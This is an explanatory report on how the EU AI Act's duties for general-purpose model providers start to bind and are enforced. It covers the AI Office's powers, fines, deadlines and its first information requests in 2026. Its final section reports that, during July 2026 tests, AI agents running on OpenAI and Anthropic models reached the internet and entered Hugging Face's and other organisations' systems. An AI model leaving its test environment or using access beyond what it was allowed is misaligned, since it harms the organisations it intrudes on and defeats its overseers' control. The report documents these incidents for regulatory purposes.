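# How new AI safety rules are first enforced, and whether earlier conduct is punished

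## When does an AI safety rule start to bind, and when can a breach be punished?

Since 2024 several governments have passed laws that put safety duties on companies that develop large AI models. These companies must typically assess a model's risks, document how they trained and tested it, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, have extra safety duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises all these providers through its AI Office. In the United States, California and New York have laws on frontier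 developers, which are companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power.

Such laws sometimes take effect in stages. From August 2025 to August 2026, providers in the EU had binding duties, but the Commission could not punish providers that ignored them. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Digital SME Alliance, a European trade body, called it "an uncomfortable coincidence" that this happened days before the Commission could fine anyone. Whether the timing matters legally depends on which duty is at issue, when the conduct began and ended, and how far back a regulator may look.

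### Four dates

Adoption is the day a legislature passes a text (in an American state, the governor's signature usually completes it). Entry into force is the day the text becomes part of the law, though it may not yet oblige anyone to do anything. The date of application is the day from which a duty binds, and the enforcement date is the day from which a regulator can investigate and punish breaches. The time between these two dates is the pre-enforcement period.

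The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. The enforcement date for those duties was 2 August 2026, more than two years after adoption.

American statutes tend to combine the later dates into one "effective date". Governor Newsom signed California's frontier law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). In New York, a note in the State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date of the whole article, including its duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes enforcement of the amended law as "delayed until January 2027", which could be misread to mean that the duties apply earlier. If they did, a developer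 that ignored them in autumn 2026 would be breaking the law but could not be punished for it, whereas under the Senate's text it would not be breaking the law at all.

Delaying penalties after a duty takes effect gives companies the time they need to prepare. A provider cannot properly document a training run unless someone kept records during it, and the European Commission (2025) conceded in its guidelines for providers that even those releasing models after August 2025 might need time to adapt their policies and procedures. The tools for compliance may also be missing. The guidelines noted that the field of outside model evaluators was still developing and that their methods might at first be inconsistent. The Commission also had yet to adopt the detailed rules on how it would evaluate models and set fines.

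The regulator has to prepare too. At the end of July 2026, days before its new powers began, the AI Office had 145 staff, a Commission official told Soares. The regulation and compliance team had 34 of them, and the AI safety team had 38. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement work, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

A legislature can allow for all this by postponing the duty or only the penalty. The EU has done both. For high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes software for recruitment and credit scoring, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028 because standards and national authorities were late. For general-purpose models, the EU had postponed only the penalty. Postponing only the penalty means that providers must start work and the regulator can learn from them before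 its first case. But it also creates a period when a company can break the law without facing a sanction at the time, and nobody can be quite sure what will happen to it afterwards.

The table also includes Texas' Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act, both of which cover more than frontier models. For New York, it gives the date of the final version, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

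| Law | Adopted or signed | Duties apply from | Breach punishable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models released on or after 2 August 2025 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | 13 June 2024 | Compliance due by 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
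| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Texas, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | 22 June 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | 22 January 2026 in law, with a grace period on fines of at least a year |

### Three kinds of early conduct

People who ask whether a regulator will punish "early" conduct may have any of three situations in mind.

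The conduct may have taken place before the duty applied. For example, a company that trained and sold a model in 2024 without publishing a summary of its training data did not breach the AI Act, because the duty to publish one did not apply until August 2025.

The conduct may instead fall wholly within the pre-enforcement period. Suppose a provider had a serious incident in January 2026 and kept it from the AI Office until reporting it in May. The provider breached the duty to report without undue delay, which already applied, but the breach ended before the Commission could fine anyone.

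The conduct may also continue past the enforcement date, as when a provider had no copyright policy in September 2025 and still had none in October 2026. Lawyers call this a continuing infringement.

Real breaches can be hard to place before or after the start of enforcement in August 2026. Many duties in the chapter on general-purpose models apply continuously. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says providers must keep their documentation up to date throughout a model's lifecycle, so a provider that never wrote any is arguably in breach every day until it does. If that is right, much of what providers neglected in 2025 was still an infringement when enforcement began, unless they had fixed it by then. Duties with a deadline are less clear. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will.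 If the provider misses that deadline, the breach could be seen as complete on the fifteenth day or as lasting until it notifies the Commission. A breach that began in spring 2026 would fall entirely before enforcement on the first view, but may still be continuing on the second.

### Whether a regulator may punish, and whether it will

Whether a regulator may punish early conduct is a separate question from whether it will. The main limit on its legal power to punish is non-retroactivity, the principle that nobody is punished under a rule or a penalty that did not exist when they acted. If the regulator could lawfully punish the conduct but waives or reduces the sanction, that is leniency. A company may escape a fine for either reason, but non-retroactivity is the more secure protection because it applies whatever the regulator thinks of the company, while leniency lasts only as long as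 the regulator keeps to it.

The European Commission explained in its guidelines that it "cannot take any enforcement actions" in the year from August 2025, because its powers had not yet started. It also chose to be lenient in that year towards companies that had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that providers can use to show that they meet their duties. According to the Commission's FAQ, if a signatory did not carry out all its commitments at once, the AI Office would regard it as acting in good faith. This leniency covers only commitments under the Code in the first year, and the Commission said in the same answer that full enforcement, including fines, would start on 2 August 2026.

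South Korea's government has had the power to fine since January 2026 but has decided not to use it during a grace period. The EU's first year was not a grace period in that sense, because there was no power to fine.

Conduct that ended before the duty applied broke no rule, so the principle of non-retroactivity bars punishing it. If an infringement continues past the enforcement date, it is fairly clear that the days after that date can be punished, but it is disputed whether the earlier days may increase the fine. The difficult case is conduct that began and ended after the duty applied but before enforcement started. The published Act already contained a provision on fines, but that provision did not yet apply. The European Commission insisted that the lack of enforcement "does not put into question the applicability of the obligations", which establishes that the conduct was unlawful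 but not that it can be fined.

### Articles 113 and 111(3) of the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the duties for providers of general-purpose models apply a year before the Commission can fine providers for breaching them. No single article states this gap, which follows from the application dates in Article 113. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated text, under which the Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026, with exceptions. Under point (b), several parts apply from 2 August 2025, including Chapter V, which contains the duties for general-purpose models, and Chapter XII on penalties, "with the exception of Article 101". Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers of these models. The powers to request information, evaluate a model and order corrective measures are in Articles 91 to 93. These articles belong to Chapter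 IX, which point (b) does not list, so they also apply from 2 August 2026.

One of the Commission's powers did start in 2025. Article 52, which is part of Chapter V, allows the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk, or to reject a provider's argument that its model has none. So for a year the Commission could decide which duties a provider had but could not act against a provider that neglected them.

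In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council rewrote much of Article 113. Their amendments entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication and six days before the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun. The amendments did not change point (b), so the enforcement date for general-purpose models stayed the same. Legal 500's briefing *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the power to fine providers of these models has applied since 2 August 2026.

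Under Article 111(3), providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025, when the duties began, "shall take the necessary steps in order to comply" by 2 August 2027. They get two more years to comply, but no exemption. Article 111(2), by contrast, leaves most high-risk systems that are on the market before the date set for them outside the Act unless their design changes significantly.

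The provider's duties in the meantime are less certain. Read literally, the article requires it to be taking steps now so that it complies by the 2027 deadline. The timeline in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives only the end date. A breach of the duty to take steps would be hard to prove unless a provider had done nothing.

The European Commission's guidelines apply the later deadline to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". An updated model therefore seems to keep the 2027 date, while a successor trained from scratch does not. This gives providers some reason to present a new release as an update to an old model. Under the guidelines, providers also need not retrain older models or make them unlearn data where this is impossible for past actions, where information on the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would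 be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each such case. This is the Commission's reading of the Act, which only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret with authority.

### Three models on 1 October 2026

A hypothetical company released one model in the EU in June 2025, a second in March 2026 and a third in September 2026. It trained each separately with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the amount of computation above which the Act presumes systemic risk. All three would therefore fall under the full set of duties, and the Act would treat them differently only because of their release dates.

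The June 2025 model falls under Article 111(3). On 1 October 2026 the company has ten months left to comply. It should be working towards compliance, but a missing risk assessment or data summary is not yet a breach that the Commission can fine. The AI Office's powers have existed since August, and Article 111(3) does not suspend them. The text leaves open whether the Office could already use a request for information to check on the "necessary steps".

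The March 2026 model had to comply from the day of its release, but the Commission could not yet punish a failure to do so. By 1 October, the Commission can request documents, evaluate the model, order changes or a recall, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the company released the model without the required risk assessment and still has not completed it on 1 October, the breach has continued for two months since enforcement began, and the company is exposed to penalties for at least that period. If the company completed the assessment in June 2026, the whole breach took place before enforcement began. The Commission wrote in its guidelines that from 2 August 2026 it would enforce against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". This wording fits the unrepaired breach but leaves unclear what happens to one repaired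 before that date.

For the September 2026 model, duties and powers were both in place on the day of release, but part of its history is still early conduct. If the training run passed the threshold in May 2026, the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission fell in mid-June at the latest, well before the enforcement date. A company's failure to meet that deadline can therefore be unenforceable, even though its duties for the model are fully enforceable from release.

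California's dates raise far fewer such questions. SB 53 had no pre-enforcement period and had been in effect for two months when the March model came out, so a breach of its duties over either of the two later models was punishable from the start. On 1 October 2026, the same company could not yet incur a penalty under New York's RAISE Act for any of the three models.

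## What can the EU's AI Office do to a model provider?

The March 2026 model in that example can illustrate the EU's enforcement procedure, assuming the company still had no risk assessment for it on 1 October. A few steps depend on an earlier one, but the Act does not require the Commission to take them all.

The Act grants the powers, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules on evaluations and fining proceedings. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the Commission's powers began.

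### The provider's duties

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models of any size to keep technical documentation, give certain information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists all these duties as grounds for complaint.

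Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the Commission counts chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among these large-scale risks. The company's missing risk assessment therefore breaches Article 55.

Article 2 of the AI Act, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. Article 54 requires most providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

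### How the AI Office learns of a breach

Under *Article 88*, only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office. A national regulator cannot open a case against a model provider, but it can ask the Commission to use its powers when the regulator needs help with its own work. For example, a regulator examining a recruitment tool may need documents about the underlying model.

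The Office can also act on its own initiative. Article 89, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, allows it to monitor whether providers comply with the Act and keep to approved codes of practice. Monitoring can easily show that a provider has not published a training-data summary, but a missing risk assessment may not be visible from outside the company. To find breaches of that kind, the Office depends more on people who know the provider well.

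There are three reporting channels, and only two of them accept reports about general-purpose models.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream-provider complaint | Companies whose AI systems use another company's general-purpose model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Breaches by providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes, if the user wishes |
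| General complaints tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches by providers or deployers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |

A downstream provider must send the AI Office a signed form that explains why it qualifies to complain and gives its reasons. The Commission promises confidential handling, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the accused provider can get access to the file when it exercises its rights of defence, and that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a case. A small company may hesitate to complain about a supplier it cannot easily replace. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the complainant gets the modest right to give its views before the Commission closes them without a fine.

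Insiders can report a provider's breaches to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among its users. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where they can answer the Office's follow-up questions anonymously. The Commission launched the tool in November 2025, but legal protection against retaliation began only on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). For about eight months, an engineer could report a breach anonymously but did not have that protection if their employer identified them.

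Anyone can use the European Commission's general *AI Act complaints tool*, but it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. This rules out an author who believes that a model provider has no copyright policy, or a campaign group worried about a missing risk assessment. They could try a national regulator instead, because *Article 85* lets anyone complain to one about a breach of the Act. The regulator could then ask the Commission to act, but only for a reason connected with the regulator's own work.

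Finally, the Scientific Panel can warn the AI Office about a model. The Panel is an advisory body for which the Commission has recruited 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under *Article 90*, as published by the Commission, the Panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the relevant facts and the Panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers after informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

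The Panel has no investigative powers of its own, so it must ask the AI Office when it needs information from a provider. The Office checks whether a request to the provider would be necessary and proportionate. Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance* (2025) adds that the Office must consider the protection of trade secrets before it prepares a decision for the Commission.

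### Requests for information

The Office may begin with a structured dialogue, a discussion with the provider before any formal request. The Commission cannot fine a provider for refusing to take part, but a formal request can follow.

*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send. The Act sets no minimum time for answering. The Commission may extend a deadline if the provider asks before it expires and gives good reasons, but must consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

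EU law often distinguishes between a simple request and a request by decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. A request by decision is a formal legal act that obliges the company to answer.

The AI Act distinguishes between simple requests for information and requests by decision for some AI systems, but not for general-purpose models. The distinction is in Article 75a, which the EU added through the Digital Omnibus in July 2026. A simple request must mention the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. A request by decision must also mention the fines for incomplete answers and the right to have the Court of Justice review the decision.

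Requests for information under Article 91 are formal and legally binding, according to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq written after the Commission sent its first requests in August 2026. The Commission can fine a model provider that intentionally or negligently fails to answer, leaves out part of what was requested, or gives incorrect or misleading information. So a provider that answers truthfully but omits its internal test results risks a fine. The Office could ask about the same company's chatbot in a simple request, which Article 91 does not provide for, and an honest but incomplete answer to that request would not risk a fine.

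The maximum fines also differ. According to the briefing, they are €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failures in responding to requests about models, and €7.5 million or 1% for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about AI systems.

It is less clear whether a provider can challenge an Article 91 request in court before answering it. Unlike Article 75a, Article 91 does not mention court review. The answer may depend largely on whether the Commission issues the request as a formal decision, as it does when the request originates with the Scientific Panel.

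### Testing the model

The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes, after consulting the AI Board. It can check compliance, but only if the information from Article 91 requests is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, with or without an earlier request. In the example, the company's answer to a request could establish that the risk assessment was missing, so the Office would test the model only to find out how dangerous it was.

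The Commission must set out the form of access in a decision. The European Commission's implementing regulation allows for access to:

- the model through an application programming interface, the route by which outside software normally uses it
- the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that the provider adjusted during training
- the computers that host the model
- the state of the system while evaluators interact with it, which they may inspect and change

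The AI Office's access can include every level that the provider's own employees have. The decision may also set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must respond. Otherwise, a provider could grant access but make the service too slow for large tests.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as needed to protect the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions might learn which weaknesses the evaluators were looking for and fix only those.

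The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or use its normal procurement procedure. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This gives the Commission more experts to choose from, because many of the people who can evaluate advanced models have probably worked with the companies that make them. The provider may object to an expert, but the Commission can end the appointment in response only if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

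### Corrective measures and commitments

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to "request" three kinds of measure from a provider where necessary and appropriate, but a provider that does not comply can be fined.

Under point (a), the Commission may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54. Under point (b), it may request measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. Under point (c), it may tell the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

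Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risks. Read literally, it therefore does not let the Commission make the company in the example write its risk assessment. The Commission can fine the company for not having one, and it can request safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern. Withdrawal under point (c) does not expressly require an evaluation, even though it is much more drastic than requesting safeguards. The Commission would still have to show that withdrawal was necessary and appropriate, which would be hard if it had never examined the model.

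For a company that earns most of its income from one model, losing the EU market could cost more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, says in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of enforcement. He bases this forecast on how other EU laws began.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation. It must first make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears to show one before a full examination. The urgency must come from a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

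A provider might challenge the legal basis for such an order. Article 93 does not mention interim measures, and the Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements and safeguards, but arguably not to give itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and the implementing regulation only sets out how it may do so quickly.

A provider of a model with systemic risk can sometimes end the matter by agreement. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission may make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. In the example, the company could promise to complete the assessment by a fixed date and to disable the model's riskiest functions until then. The Commission would get safeguards sooner than through a contested case, and the company would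 avoid a finding against it.

The Commission may reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if those commitments were based on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. But Article 101 does not list breaking a binding commitment as a separate ground for a fine. By contrast, Article 75c, which the Omnibus added for AI systems, expressly treats such a breach as non-compliance.

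### The provider's right to respond

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must give reasons for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before taking it. The Commission can skip the response period if the matter is too urgent.

The Commission can investigate a provider without opening formal proceedings, so the provider may have answered several requests before it learns that a fine is possible. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, which set out what it thinks the provider did wrong. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply. It can ask for more time, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline.

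The reply can be up to 50 pages long, with up to 4,700 characters per page. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The rules provide for written observations but not an oral hearing. A dispute about how to interpret a safety test could be hard to fit into this format, although the provider can attach the underlying data.

The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal papers and similar material. The provider must name these people in advance, and they cannot be its employees. The engineers who built the model may therefore be unable to read some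 of the evidence about it, and must rely on outside experts who are not allowed to tell them what it contains.

The Commission has no deadline for finishing an investigation, but it has only five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the infringement is continuing, from the day it ends. If the company in the example ends its infringement by completing its risk assessment on 1 March 2027, the Commission has until 1 March 2032. A request for information in February 2030 would restart the five years, which would then run until February 2035. Invitations to a structured dialogue and requests for access to a model have the same effect. The Commission can restart the period repeatedly, but not beyond ten years in total, which in this example is 1 March 2037. The period pauses only while the Court of Justice is considering the Commission's decision.

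### How the Commission sets a fine

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* lists four things for which the Commission can fine a provider:

- breaching the relevant provisions of the Act
- failing to comply with a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failing to comply with a measure under Article 93
- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation

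In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. If the provider's managers knew the risk assessment was missing and released the model anyway, the breach was intentional. If they miscalculated the computing power used in training and wrongly believed the model fell below the threshold for systemic risk, the Commission would have to show that a careful company would have noticed the error.

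When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Releasing a highly capable model with no risk assessment is presumably graver than publishing a training-data summary with a section missing, and a year-long breach is worse than a two-month one. The fine must also be proportionate and appropriate, yet large enough to deter. Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation contains a formula for calculating the fine from these factors, so the first decisions will matter a good deal to other providers.

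When setting a fine, the Commission must also take into account binding commitments under Article 93 and commitments the provider made in a code of practice. This gives the Code of Practice some legal weight, but the Act does not specify how much or guarantee a reduction. Article 101 also refers only to commitments "made", without adding that the provider must have kept them. It would be strange if a company could get a smaller fine by signing the Code and then ignoring it, and the Commission would have good grounds to refuse a reduction because fines must be proportionate and dissuasive.

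The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the Act even if the provider has signed the Code. To fine a signatory for breaking a promise in the Code, the Commission would have to show that the provider also failed in a duty under the Act, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks, because Article 101 refers to breaches of the Act. The AI Office's promise to treat signatories as acting in good faith during the first year was a separate policy, with no basis in Article 101.

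A provider that has not signed the Code must show that it complies by other adequate means. This will probably take more work, because the Office has to judge the provider's own methods without a common standard. The Commission assesses whether such codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking the utmost account of the AI Board's opinion, and must publish the result. If the Commission found a gap in the Code, a provider could rely less confidently on having followed the Code.

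### The maximum fine

Fines on a model provider can reach 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. For a provider with a turnover of €300 million, 3% is only €9 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 5% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

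These are maximums, and proportionality should keep most fines below them. It is unclear which year's turnover sets the ceiling, because Article 101 refers to the "preceding" year without specifying what event it precedes. In EU competition cases, the Commission uses the year before its decision. If it did the same here, a provider's maximum fine would rise from €150 million to €600 million if its turnover grew from €5 billion to €20 billion during an investigation. It is also unclear whether one ceiling covers all of a provider's failures or whether, for example, a missing risk assessment and a misleading answer about it could each lead to a fine of up to 3%.

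### Review by the Court of Justice

A provider can ask the Court of Justice to review a fine. The Court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines under Article 101, so it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine based on its own view of the right amount. An appeal is therefore somewhat risky for a provider that received a low fine.

The Court will also be able to settle some uncertainties in the text, including whether point (a) of Article 93 really excludes the duties in Article 55, but only when a case reaches it. If providers mostly offer commitments or correct their breaches during a dialogue, the Commission's reading could go untested for years.

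### Separate powers over AI systems

The Omnibus left the powers over general-purpose models in Articles 91 to 93 and 101 unchanged. Its main effect on enforcement was to give the AI Office powers over AI systems as well. The Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on the company's own model. It also supervises AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including critical infrastructure and systems that law enforcement authorities provide.

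A company that makes both a model and a chatbot can therefore face two procedures. In a case about the chatbot, the Office can inspect the company's premises and charge it for the costs of enforcement. According to the briefing on Mondaq, the Office can also interview people during an inspection. In a case about the model, Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Office enter premises, so it must rely on documents and access to the model itself.

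In a case about an AI system, the Office can also impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to PPC Land. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be about €2.7 million a day. Article 101 mentions such payments when it describes how to set the amount of a sanction, and the implementing regulation includes them in its time limits, but neither expressly gives the Commission the power to impose them on a model provider. If it lacks this power, a provider that refuses access to its model risks a fine, but not a penalty that grows each day.

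## What has the EU done with its new powers so far?

Between August and early December 2026, the European Commission used one of its new powers over model providers, the power to request information. It wrote to more than 30 companies in August and sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. By early December it had not announced a model evaluation, a corrective measure, formal proceedings or a fine under the rules for general-purpose models. On 2 December it wrote to several technology companies about "nudification" apps, but under a different law.

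| Sent | Recipients | Subject | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | About 10 developers of the most advanced models | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring after release | AI Act |
| August 2026 | About 20 companies | Copyright and training data | AI Act |
| 6 November 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Incidents in which their models entered outside systems | AI Act |
| 2 December 2026 | Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta | Apps that generate fake nude images of real people | Digital Services Act |

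### The incidents of July 2026

In tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep isolated, their models broke into other organisations' computer systems.

The attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* dates the start to an evaluation on 9 July. An agent left its test environment, reached the internet and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Reports differ on the number of agents. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes a single agent running on two models, while ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* says the two models generated more than 700 agents, which worked together.

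Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs. It found that three versions of its Claude model had entered the systems of three organisations, which it did not name, according to Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*. Anthropic said the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular. It also said Claude had not escaped its test environment, or deliberately tried to, in any of the three cases.

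All four intrusions took place before the Commission's powers began on 2 August, since Anthropic announced its cases on 30 July. Whether the Commission can now fine a company for something that happened in July is a separate legal question.

On 31 July, officials said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". The officials did not say when the companies had reported the incidents. The dates matter because both companies have signed the Code of Practice, which gives signatories five days from learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to send a first report.

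By November the Commission was less satisfied with what it knew. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president responsible for technology, told ECO and other journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall view. It had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The July statement covered only the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed, so it is consistent with her remarks. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen had by then also cited incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators.

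As her remark about unaware companies suggests, the reporting duty has a weakness, because a company can report only what it has noticed. Anthropic, for example, found its three cases by searching old records. The AI Office therefore depends on how well providers monitor their own tests, which it had begun to ask about.

### The August requests

Before its powers began, the European Commission said it would start informally. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it described technical compliance dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice" and said the AI Office might use its formal powers where the dialogues were not sufficient. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the approach before August was very cooperative.

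The Office sent its first requests about three weeks after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, whether they use independent outside evaluators, and how they monitor models already on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the AI Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

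The Commission enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should be done. Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that advanced models were becoming harder to evaluate and that good evaluations needed expertise and enough time. In Lisbon she called the use of outside experts an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make a model behave dangerously, but it does not require outsiders to do the work. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing" as alternatives. The Code of Practice contains a firmer commitment to outside evaluators, but it allows exceptions. Meta has not signed the Code, Soares reports, so it could argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

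The other set of requests concerned copyright. According to Mondaq, these requests went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal dialogues with the Office. The companies had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. These cases were easy for a new regulator to find, and they fit the Commission's stated policy of using formal powers when dialogue fails, although here dialogue had never begun.

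Virkkunen says about 10 companies received requests about safety and about 20 received requests about copyright. Mondaq says more than 30 received the copyright requests alone, but Virkkunen's figures are probably right, since Boursorama reported on 1 September that the Commission had written to just over 30 companies on the two subjects together. Mätzler describes the division a little differently, saying that providers of models with systemic risk received "additional questions" on their Article 55 duties, which suggests that they also had to answer some of the general ones.

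The Commission at first refused to name the recipients. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) could report only that they were across the world. On 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?* also names Google.

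The Commission said in early October that several providers had already answered, but did not name them, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). In November Virkkunen said that the companies had replied to the safety questions and that the Office was analysing their answers.

### When the first requests went out, and in what form

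Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to Saturday 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because on 26 August Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies had been sent requests about safety, security and training. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests, which she published that weekend, according to The Star.

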